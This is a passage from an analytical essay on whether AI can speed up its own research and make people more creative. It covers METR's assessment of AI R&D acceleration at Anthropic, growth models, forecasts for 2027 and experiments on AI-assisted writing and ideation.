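Chiang expects such artists to remain rare, because AI companies want products that generate a lot from very little effort by the user. Miller has said that he could not get comparable results from later versions of DALL-E. But Chiang's claim about business was already doubtful when he made it. ControlNet, a free tool that researchers released in 2023, lets a user fix a figure's pose or draw the outlines before an image generator fills in the rest. The objection is harder to answer for novels, because a program that needed 100,000 words of instructions to produce a 100,000-word book would save little work.

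Other critics accept part of Ted Chiang's case. Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, considers AI art real but not revolutionary. Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, agrees that AI was not writing good poetry. He finds the reason mysterious, but he understands Chiang to believe that the technology itself prevents good art.

Chiang also argues that art, like an apology, is an act of communication, and that ChatGPT has nothing it wants to communicate. People have said "I'm sorry" countless times, but a sincere apology still means something because a particular person means it. He may be right about ChatGPT, but this does not rule out art by people who use it, just as someone who sends a printed card can still be sincere.

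### Skill gained through difficulty

Chiang compares using ChatGPT for a college essay to bringing a forklift into the weight room. The weights go up, but the student gets no stronger. The fantasy novelist Brandon Sanderson bases his view of art on the same idea in his talk *The Hidden Cost of AI Art* (2026). According to *Brandon Sanderson vs. AI Art*, he considered several common objections to AI art and decided that none explained why it turns his stomach. He concluded instead, as *You Are Still The Art* summarises it, that a book or painting is a receipt for the work, and the real art is what happened to the person who made it. However much someone refines the prompts, he says in Winter Is Coming's *Brandon Sanderson has 'a bone to pick' with AI 'artists'*, "you aren't making the art".

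Narayanan, who is far more hopeful about AI, accepts much of this. He warns that people who use AI for tasks they have not mastered will lose what little skill they have, so he tries to learn a task himself first. He spends about ten hours a week learning new topics and ways of working. If he is not exhausted at the end of the day, he thinks he has handed too much to AI. Researchers have begun running experiments on such losses of skill.

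But some difficulties teach an artist nothing. Failing to raise £20,000 for a film does not make a student a better director, and Neuralink's patient Alex did not need paralysis to make him creative. Rewriting a bad scene until it works, however, teaches the writer why it was bad. An AI tool that removes the need for fundraising but leaves the rewriting to the writer should pass Sanderson's test. If it also rewrote the scene, the user would gain little except practice in judging scenes, which is a real but narrower skill.

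Sanderson opens his talk by profoundly disagreeing with the film critic Roger Ebert, who declared in 2010 that video games could never be art. Ebert had underrated what people could do in a medium he did not work in, and that warning may apply to Sanderson's own view of AI. People who spend years making things with AI may also find difficulties in it that outsiders cannot see.

Across a population, the effect depends on what people would have done without AI. Suppose a thousand people start making songs with AI, and 20 of them would otherwise have learned an instrument. If half of those 20 never learn one, there will be ten fewer musicians who have gone through what Sanderson describes. The other 980 would never have learned an instrument anyway, so even a little practice at choosing between melodies is more than they would have had.

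### Predictions that AI has overtaken

Several of the sceptics' predictions about what AI would be unable to do now look wrong. The 2021 nickname "stochastic parrots" implies that language models merely string words together by probability. Aaronson (2026) used it jokingly in the title of *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, but many readers missed the joke. At dinner the night before the news, someone had asked him whether such a proof was still several years away. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, forecasters a week earlier still expected the proof in 2035.

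The proof also weakens one of Narayanan's claims. In July 2026 he said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the eureka moments in which a scientist connects seemingly unrelated fields. Four months later, Claude supplied the unexpected connection behind the Riemann proof. Narayanan had allowed for exceptions in narrow domains and called his explanations hypotheses, but this exception involved the most famous problem in mathematics. The proof still fits his broader point that AI is much better where a computer can check the answer, since Lean could check this one.

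The sceptics' case is less reassuring than it used to be. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitively test, including some of the work of improving AI. Walsh's remark that learning algorithms had not improved themselves was true in 2016, but it no longer gives his argument much support. His forecast of 30 or 40 years to superhuman AI also looks too slow, at least for mathematics, where Lin (2026), in *Intelligence as Infrastructure*, judges that machines now outdo anyone who has ever lived.

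Chiang called AI fiction "terrible" in 2024, but Reimers and Waldfogel's figures for 2025 suggest that many books written with AI help at least pleased their buyers. Chiang also wrote that rats had learned to drive small vehicles in 24 practice sessions, while no program could learn even a simple task in 24 trials without advance information about it. This was doubtful even then, because language models could already pick up simple made-up rules from a few examples in a prompt. His argument would have been stronger if he had compared how much experience rats and models needed beforehand, since the models had been trained on a large part of the internet.

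Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes both predictions. Even if both are wrong, organisations may still take decades to adapt to AI, and the first two years cannot show how long they will take.

People also still have a part in research. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that they set the agenda, supply the first strategies and have to interpret the AI's results. One of them is a 16-year-old high-school student who has solved open problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, with an AI pipeline she built and runs from a laptop. Her results need not change the mind of a sceptic about the singularity, but a sceptic about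 AI and creativity has to decide how much of the work was hers, and building the pipeline counts in her favour.

Better AI would not refute Chiang's argument from choices or Sanderson's argument from difficulty. If an AI system wrote the best novel of 2027 from a one-line prompt, Chiang would have been wrong about how good AI fiction could get. But the person who typed the prompt would still have chosen very little of the book and learned almost nothing about writing one.

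## Whether AI research can speed itself up without limit

Good expected each improvement in machine intelligence to make the next one easier, while Walsh expects returns to diminish. Both expectations fit into a single growth equation:

dA/dt = k·A^(1+e)

Here *A* is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and *k* sets the initial pace. The number *e* determines whether each advance makes the next one easier or harder. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, k·A^e, which rises as technology improves if *e* is positive, stays constant if *e* is zero, and falls if *e* is negative.

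Suppose *k* is 0.05 a year and *A* starts at 1, so that technology begins by growing at 5 per cent a year whatever *e* is. The solutions for three values of *e* are:

e = 0.5: A = 1/(1 − 0.025t)²

e = 0: A = exp(0.05t)

e = −0.5: A = (1 + 0.025t)²

| Years | e = 0.5 | e = 0 | e = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 16 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 39 | 1,600 | 7.0 | 3.9 |
| 40 | infinite | 7.4 | 4.0 |

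When *e* is 0.5, technology becomes infinite after 40 years, and most of the rise comes near the end. When *e* is zero, as in the simplest version of Kurzweil's model, technology doubles about every 14 years forever. When *e* is −0.5, technology still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The first takes about 17 years, the second 23 and the third 33.

The size of *e* matters as well as its sign. Technology becomes infinite after 1/(k·e) years, so if *e* were 0.01, this would take 2,000 years. Physical limits also prevent *e* from staying positive forever. If it stayed at 0.5 until technology had improved a hundredfold and then dropped below zero, that improvement would take 36 years and technology would never become infinite. This would still transform the world, so the useful question is how far AI research can go before *e* turns negative.

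### Why ideas get harder to find

For most of the past century *e* seems to have been negative. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. Chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for decades, but doing so eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the whole American economy, research productivity had fallen by a factor of about 41 since the 1930s, halving roughly every 13 years. Growth continued only because the country kept adding researchers.

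Chips look like a bad case partly because they improved so much over those years. Bloom and his co-authors estimated how much harder research gets for a given amount of progress. In their model, growth per researcher is proportional to *A*^(−*b*), where *A* is chip density or the economy's overall productivity, and *b* is about 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the whole economy. Each doubling of chip density cut growth per researcher by about 13 per cent, while each doubling of the economy's overall productivity cut it by about 88 per cent.

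If the number of researchers stays fixed, *e* is −b, and progress slows in both cases. AI could change this by supplying more researchers. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, shows that automating more and more research tasks can keep growth going after the human research workforce stops expanding. If machines take over every task, growth can explode.

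A simplified version of their argument shows what this depends on. Suppose AI does all the research, and the number of AI researchers that a company can run rises in proportion to A^m. The growth equation becomes:

dA/dt = k·A^m·A^(1−b) = k·A^(1+m−b)

So *e* equals m − b, and research speeds up without limit if AI researchers multiply faster than ideas get harder to find. If doubling the level of technology lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, *m* is 1. With the figure for chips, *e* is then 0.8 and progress speeds up without limit, but with the figure for the whole economy, *e* is −2.1 and progress slows down, even though machines do all the research. The estimates of *b* come from decades of human research, and the record for AI software is much shorter, so these estimates don't settle whether AI research would speed up or slow down.

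### When part of the work stays slow

That calculation assumes that research needs only researchers. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which AI can speed up 50. If AI does its half ten times as fast, the project takes 55 days and the pace is 1.8 times what it was. If AI does its half instantly, the project still takes 50 days, so infinite speed on half of the work only doubles the pace. In general:

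pace = 1/(f + (1 − f)/s)

Here *f* is the fraction of the time that AI cannot shorten, and *s* is the speed-up on the rest. Even if *f* is a tenth, the pace cannot rise more than tenfold, however large *s* is. This is why Aghion, Jones and Jones think that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, applies the same reasoning to programmers, as Narayanan did. If a company's code output rises beyond the limit, the company must have found a way round the bottleneck or be writing code it would not have bothered with before. Kwa warns that others at METR disagree with some of the assumptions behind this analysis.

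A bottleneck limits the pace of research only while it lasts. In AI research, half the work might consist of choosing experiments and waiting for them to run on scarce chips. If AI couldn't speed up that half, research could go at most twice as fast. If AI learned to choose experiments well, the slow part might shrink to a quarter of the original work, and research could then go up to four times as fast.

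### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

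The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of AI ability. From October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

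Outsiders cannot check more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the conclusions unsurprising but regrets that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's willingness to publish an alarming finding about its host counts in its favour, but "no obvious bottleneck" is hard to assess without knowing what METR examined.

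Another possible explanation for the public scores is that Anthropic benefited from the same training method as OpenAI, but later. The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Few people credited AI agents with that acceleration, because the agents of the time were not good enough. Anthropic's models did not begin improving about twice as fast until late 2025. If AI had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, one might expect the best models to be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not.

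METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the fast progress in late 2025. It thinks AI is the main reason progress remains fast now, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. The public figures therefore fit either explanation, and anyone who prefers METR's has to trust its judgement of evidence they cannot see.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if METR is right, AI must be helping researchers much more than a doubling in the pace of progress suggests. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the training method. If these two used to contribute equally to progress, and progress doubles while computing power grows at its old rate, efficiency has to improve three times as fast as before. Cotra puts the likely range for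 this speedup in efficiency at two to three times.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments are about equally important:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)

With no extra computing, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that roughly ten times the labour is needed. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI multiplies their work about twelvefold, which is close to Cotra's figure, though people often misjudge their own speed.

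Cotra's formula allows more acceleration than a strict bottleneck would, because enough labour can always make up for scarce computing. If half of research time were spent waiting for experiments that nobody could shorten or replace, discovery could never go three times as fast. Even on her formula, doubling the rate of discovery again without more computing would take four times as much labour, or about forty times what the researchers could do without AI.

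### Longer tasks and better predictions

METR also measures the difficulty of the tasks that AI agents can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an agent. The agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, and that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 131 days since 2023, or roughly sevenfold growth a year. The November estimate uses new and harder tasks, so acceleration may not explain the whole difference.

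An agent with a horizon of 27 hours cannot necessarily replace an employee for 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people METR times are like new hires, who know little about the project, and that the tasks have clear goals that a computer can score. Agents do worse on messier work. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks of a given length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

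Equal proportional increases in the time horizon are also not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend is more reliable than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, while a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It could not test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling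 time.

Time horizons are good evidence that AI can do more and more of the programming in AI research, but they cannot show that AI is the reason for its own improvement, because companies also bought many more chips and hired more people while the horizons grew.

OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text, show a sharper change. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published them for 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The yearly improvement in perplexity rose from about 2 per cent to about 14 per cent.

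*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for much of the jump, so it would be a mistake to conclude that OpenAI's research is going seven times as fast. OpenAI had failed for about two years to train much larger base models, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company solved these problems, it could apply all that human work and also use the computing power it had built up in the meantime. gw does not claim that this explanation is definitely right, but thinks any other has to account for the jump better.

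Broader measures of ability also show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use the extra text they write while working on a problem. If so, a model could become much better at prediction without an equal jump in what it can do. The loss figures show that pretraining can still improve quickly, which many people had doubted, but they are weak evidence that AI caused the improvement. Lorica notes that Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of new training methods as early as 2027, which would be a better test.

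### The forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in response to METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

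The forecasters reach these dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending a graph of how much of Anthropic's research is automated gives late 2027, and extending the staff's estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when the forecasters keep only the runs that match METR's finding. This date is earlier because the model assumes that automation will speed progress up further.

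The dates are close together, but the methods are far from independent. Most rely on information from Anthropic, and several rely on METR's estimate of the acceleration or of how much of it is due to AI. If nostalgebraist is right about where the acceleration came from, several of the dates move later together. Lifland and colleagues also mention a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson that gives superintelligence in around a year, but only if software improvements alone are enough for a runaway, which people dispute.

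The group's own record is another reason for caution. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave only an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. His version of the model put the chance of AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times by November at less than 4 per cent, and the group now thinks this has happened. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing the miss, but if one report could show the model to be so far off, it could be wrong again, in either direction.

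### Software research and laboratory science

The growth equation helps to show what the recent measurements leave open. Because the growth rate is k·A^e, anyone who knows how much technology and its growth rate have both risen can solve for *e*. If technology improved tenfold while its growth rate doubled, then:

e = ln 2 / ln 10 ≈ 0.3

This works only if nothing else changed. The doubling might have come from a single increase in *k*, such as a better training method that every company can adopt once. In that case, progress would continue at the faster pace without accelerating further. If *e* is positive, the pace should soon double again without another such invention. One doubling at one company is not enough to tell which is happening, but the difference should be clear by the end of 2027.

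Runaway acceleration is most plausible in software research, because an AI agent can have an idea, write the code, run the experiment and read the result without waiting for anyone outside the data centre. Companies can also run as many copies of an AI system as they have chips for, so the number of copies can grow much faster than any human workforce. The evidence makes further acceleration over the next year or two more likely than not, unless companies choose to slow down, but it does not show that the acceleration will continue without limit. Once a company has used up the easy improvements in software, it will have to wait for more chips, which take factories and electricity to produce.

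Laboratory science has more steps that take a fixed amount of time. Cells need days to grow, and mice need months to age. Suppose a new drug takes three years to design and nine to test in people. If AI made the design instant, the drug would take nine years instead of twelve, so the pace would rise by only a third. Scientists who already have a backlog of untested ideas would gain little from an AI that only gave them more ideas.

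But AI can also improve the choice of what to test, which a calculation about speed leaves out. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. If AI chose candidates well enough to cut that to eight in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, though each would take as long as before. Laboratories could also run more experiments at once if they had money for the robots and space. So a large increase in discoveries is possible, but an explosion in Good's sense is much less likely while experiments remain slow.

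### The whole economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a paper he circulated in 2015, the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus asks what signs an approaching singularity would leave in economic statistics. He divides the economy into information, which gets cheaper very quickly, and everything else. If people and firms can easily replace other things with information, its share of the economy approaches 100%, and the economy eventually grows as fast as computing does. If they cannot, they spend a shrinking share of their money on information, and the slow parts of the economy hold back growth.

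Nordhaus turned this into a set of tests. Before a singularity, information should take a growing share of spending, productivity and wages should grow faster and faster, and machinery prices should fall faster. Capital owners should receive a growing share of national income, and computers and software should make up a growing share of capital. Most of the tests came out negative. The two capital trends were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that a singularity would still be about a century or more away.

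The version he published in a journal in 2021 came to the same conclusion, but its data end before ChatGPT's release. The rush to build data centres since then has probably raised computing's share of capital. A rise in that share is one of the easier tests to pass, because investors can build data centres even if the boom they hope for never comes. A lasting acceleration in productivity across the whole economy would be much stronger evidence.

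The economist Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, updates the argument by asking how much more computation people will buy as it gets much cheaper. Economists call this response the elasticity of demand. If the price falls to a tenth and the elasticity is 1, people buy ten times as much and spend the same as before. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy about three times as much and their spending falls by two-thirds. If it is 1.5, they buy about 32 times as much and their spending triples. For decades the elasticity has been so close to 1 that information technology's share of the economy has hardly changed.

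Quiggin describes two possible outcomes. If superintelligent agents arrive, AI could grow so fast that it takes over the economy. Otherwise, AI may transform fields such as coding and mathematics and leave many others largely unchanged. Society would still benefit, but investors would lose most of the money they put into data centres. In late November he found the second outcome a little more plausible, because spending on AI seemed to be levelling off, but he added that nobody could be sure.

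Spending on today's AI is an uncertain guide to what people would pay for much better AI. A firm that has bought all the coding help it wants might still pay far more for a system that could run a whole department. But if revenue stalls before such systems exist, AI companies will find it harder to buy the chips their research needs. Weak demand from ordinary customers could therefore slow a runaway in software, even if *e* is positive.

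Quiggin first wrote about the subject in a 2005 review of *The Singularity Is Near*. His copy took six weeks to arrive by post from America, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. By then he could also download many books in minutes for a few cents. Songs, stories and software can also be downloaded, and AI can produce them without a factory. The supply of new creative work could therefore grow enormously even while houses, travel and hospital care improve only slowly.

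## Whether AI makes an individual more creative

People could make more songs and stories with AI without becoming more creative, because AI might supply everything good in them. A person who uses AI could become more creative in two senses. She might produce better work while she has the tool, or she might get better at finding and developing ideas, so that some of the benefit should remain when she works without it. The Renaissance case requires only better work, as long as enough of it is hers. Kurzweil promises greater ability, though he expects people to stay connected to the AI permanently. Most experiments measure only what people produce with AI, and the few that take it away have less encouraging results.

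### How researchers measure creativity

Psychologists often use short tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. In the alternate uses test, people get a few minutes to list unusual uses for an object such as a brick, and researchers score the number of ideas and their originality. In the divergent association task, people name ten words that are as unrelated as possible, and a computer calculates how far apart the meanings are. These tests are quick enough to give to thousands of people. However, they barely measure value, the other half of the definition of creativity, so someone can score well by suggesting a use for a brick that nobody would want.

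A high score on a creativity test doesn't guarantee good creative work either. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the results of 28 studies and found that AI systems working alone did clearly better than people on the alternate uses test but clearly worse at creative writing.

Researchers usually assess finished work by asking several people to rate it separately and then checking how well they agree. The result can depend on who the raters are. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers from master's programmes in creative writing compete with three AI models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked only from prompts, expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7 per cent of comparisons. After the models were further trained on the authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI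 writing in 62 per cent. Lay judges preferred the AI writing in both cases, so an experiment with lay raters might find that AI improved a text when experts would think it had made it worse.

AI systems are poor judges of whether AI makes an individual more creative, although they can rate work more cheaply than people can. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) relies on human raters because the AI judges ranked texts inconsistently and favoured AI-written ones.

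Market outcomes, such as sales, show whether people outside a laboratory valued the work. They also reflect advertising, fame and luck, and they leave out work that is never sold, such as a poem written for a friend. Authors also choose whether to use AI, and a successful author who uses it might have sold just as many books without it.

### Better stories from less creative writers

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each writer to work without AI, with the option of getting one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of getting up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

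Access to one AI-generated idea raised the stories' novelty ratings by 5.4 per cent, and access to five raised them by 8.1 per cent. Usefulness ratings, which included whether a publisher might develop the story into a book, rose by 3.7 and 9.0 per cent. Most of the benefit went to writers who had scored low on the divergent association task. With five ideas, their stories were rated 10.7 per cent more novel and up to 26.6 per cent better written. That brought them level with the most creative writers, whom the ideas barely helped.

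AI could improve writers' work without making anyone more imaginative. Suppose the AI's ideas rate 6 out of 10, and each writer uses the better of her own idea and the AI's. A writer whose ideas rate 4 gains two points, and one whose ideas rate 7 gains nothing. If the AI's ideas later improve to 8, both writers end up with 8, although neither writer's own ideas have improved.

The real writers did more than choose between ideas, since they had to turn a three-sentence idea into a story. But a starting idea makes up much more of an eight-sentence story than of a novel, so the gains might be much smaller for longer work. The writers themselves noticed no improvement, as those with access to AI rated their own stories no higher than those without it rated theirs.

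### What later trials found

Researchers who combine many experiments need a common scale. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel used Hedges' *g*, which, apart from a small correction, is:

g = (average score with AI − average score without AI) / standard deviation

Across 21 comparisons involving 2,798 people, Holzner and colleagues found that people working with AI scored higher on creative work than people working alone, with a *g* of 0.27. This means the average scores differed by 0.27 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores typically vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would score higher than about 61 per cent of people working alone, compared with 50 per cent if AI made no difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.53, and it includes zero when certain comparisons are left out.

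Laypeople gained much more (*g* = 0.65), while academics and business people showed roughly no gain. The review also found a clear benefit from GPT-3.5 but none from GPT-4, even though GPT-4 was the more creative of the two when working alone. This may be because all seven comparisons with laypeople used GPT-3.5. Six of the seven also came from a single paper, so these figures can't show how much of the gain came from the people, the model or the tasks. The academic group also includes students, so its result is weak evidence about experts.

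A newer analysis covers far more experiments, though many of them have little to do with creativity. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a system of AI agents that finds new trials and adds them to a running average. By October 2026 it had drawn 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people with generative AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

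Suppose a person scores 50 alone, the AI scores 70 alone, and together they score 63. The AI raises her score by 13 points, but she would have done better to leave the work to it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. They checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some of the figures may be wrong.

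*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the division of work between people and AI matters in story-writing. In its experiment, which involved 333 people and 427 stories, chains of contributors planned, wrote, reviewed and revised the stories. Non-expert judges found the stories from all-AI chains more creative than those from all-human chains. Creativity ratings fell when a person did the revising in an otherwise AI chain, but not when a person did the planning. Few authors would choose to pass a story between strangers, as the all-human chains did, so the comparison may understate what one person can do alone.

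In *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly gave ChatGPT accounts to half of 250 employees at a Chinese technology consulting firm. About a week later, supervisors who didn't know about the experiment rated the creativity of employees with ChatGPT at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.05 for the others. The difference was 1.25 standard deviations, which is very large for one week. Outside raters, who read each employee's written suggestions for protecting privacy at work, found a difference in novelty of only 0.35. Supervisors may have counted faster or more polished work as creative, so the smaller figure is probably a better guide to how novel the employees' ideas were.

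A single score can also hide opposite effects. In *Generative AI as a cognitive support tool in early-stage design ideation* (Lin, 2026), 32 design students worked both with and without AI. Experts rated the AI-assisted work higher for how it framed the problem and explained how the design would work, but rated the unaided work higher for innovation and for its proposed solutions.

Experienced people seem to gain less when AI mainly contributes ideas. *Fabula* (2026) describes a writing tool that 25 creative professionals and novices tried. Novices and people from the film industry rated its support for creativity highest, while experienced writers had mixed views. But experts may gain more when AI takes over routine work. *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (2024), by Nan Jia and colleagues, reports an experiment at a telemarketing company, which is described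 in the literature review *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*. AI did the repetitive first part of the job, and employees then had to solve customers' problems. The more skilled employees benefited more.

### When someone has to carry out the idea

Raters often judge a proposal before anyone has tried it, and a proposal that sounds clever may not work. In an earlier study, experts judged AI-generated research ideas more novel than those of human researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested what happened when people carried out ideas from both sources. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea about language technology. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Reviewers then scored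 the projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. They finished slightly behind the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that gap could be due to chance. Their scores also fell more than those of the human ideas, and this difference is much less likely to be due to chance. Si and colleagues also found that an idea's score before the project was carried out was usually a poor guide to its score afterwards.

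Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and AI systems have since proved famous conjectures, so the gap may well be smaller now. The problem with judging untested ideas remains, and it affects research proposals, inventions and business plans more than stories, because someone who rates a story can read the finished work.

### Taking the AI away

If using AI develops people's own creativity, they should be more creative afterwards when they work without it. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments with 1,100 people. In the first, participants did three rounds of the alternate uses test, which involves thinking of creative uses for an object. In each round, some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, some saw seven general strategies for finding ideas, and others had no help. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute before doing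 the test with a new object and no help.

The people who had seen ideas did about as well as those who had never had help. Those who had seen strategies produced less original ideas than the unaided group, even though the strategies were meant to work like a coach. In the second experiment, participants had to find a word that links three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". People scored higher while they had answers from the AI. Afterwards, those who had received hints scored about 10.6 percentage points lower than those who had worked alone throughout.

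Kumar and colleagues show that a few minutes of AI help did not make people more creative immediately afterwards. But the experiments lasted only about 10 to 12 minutes, so they cannot show whether months of practice with AI would help or harm creativity. Seven strategies on a screen are also a poor substitute for a coach who watches someone work.

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 61 students, half of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks on five consecutive days. On the fifth day, the ChatGPT group scored 39.8 for novelty on the alternate uses test, compared with 14.8 for the other students. The next day everyone worked without ChatGPT, and the group that had used it scored 17.6, compared with 13.0 for the others. Each student's novelty score was the sum of the ratings for all their ideas, so part of the ChatGPT group's lead on the fifth day came from listing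 more ideas.

The ChatGPT users lost most of their advantage but remained slightly ahead, although Liu and colleagues conclude that creativity returned to its starting level. With about 30 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest lasting gain. The results from day 30 are inconclusive because the paper's text reports no difference in novelty, while one table shows a significant difference favouring the ChatGPT users.

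How people use AI may explain why some gains last. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Those who had used AI did better on a test taken without it, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had let it write for them. But students chose how to use the AI, so those who used it as a tutor may simply have been more eager to learn. The tests also measured knowledge, which helps with creative work, rather than creativity itself.

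### Effort, skill and judgement

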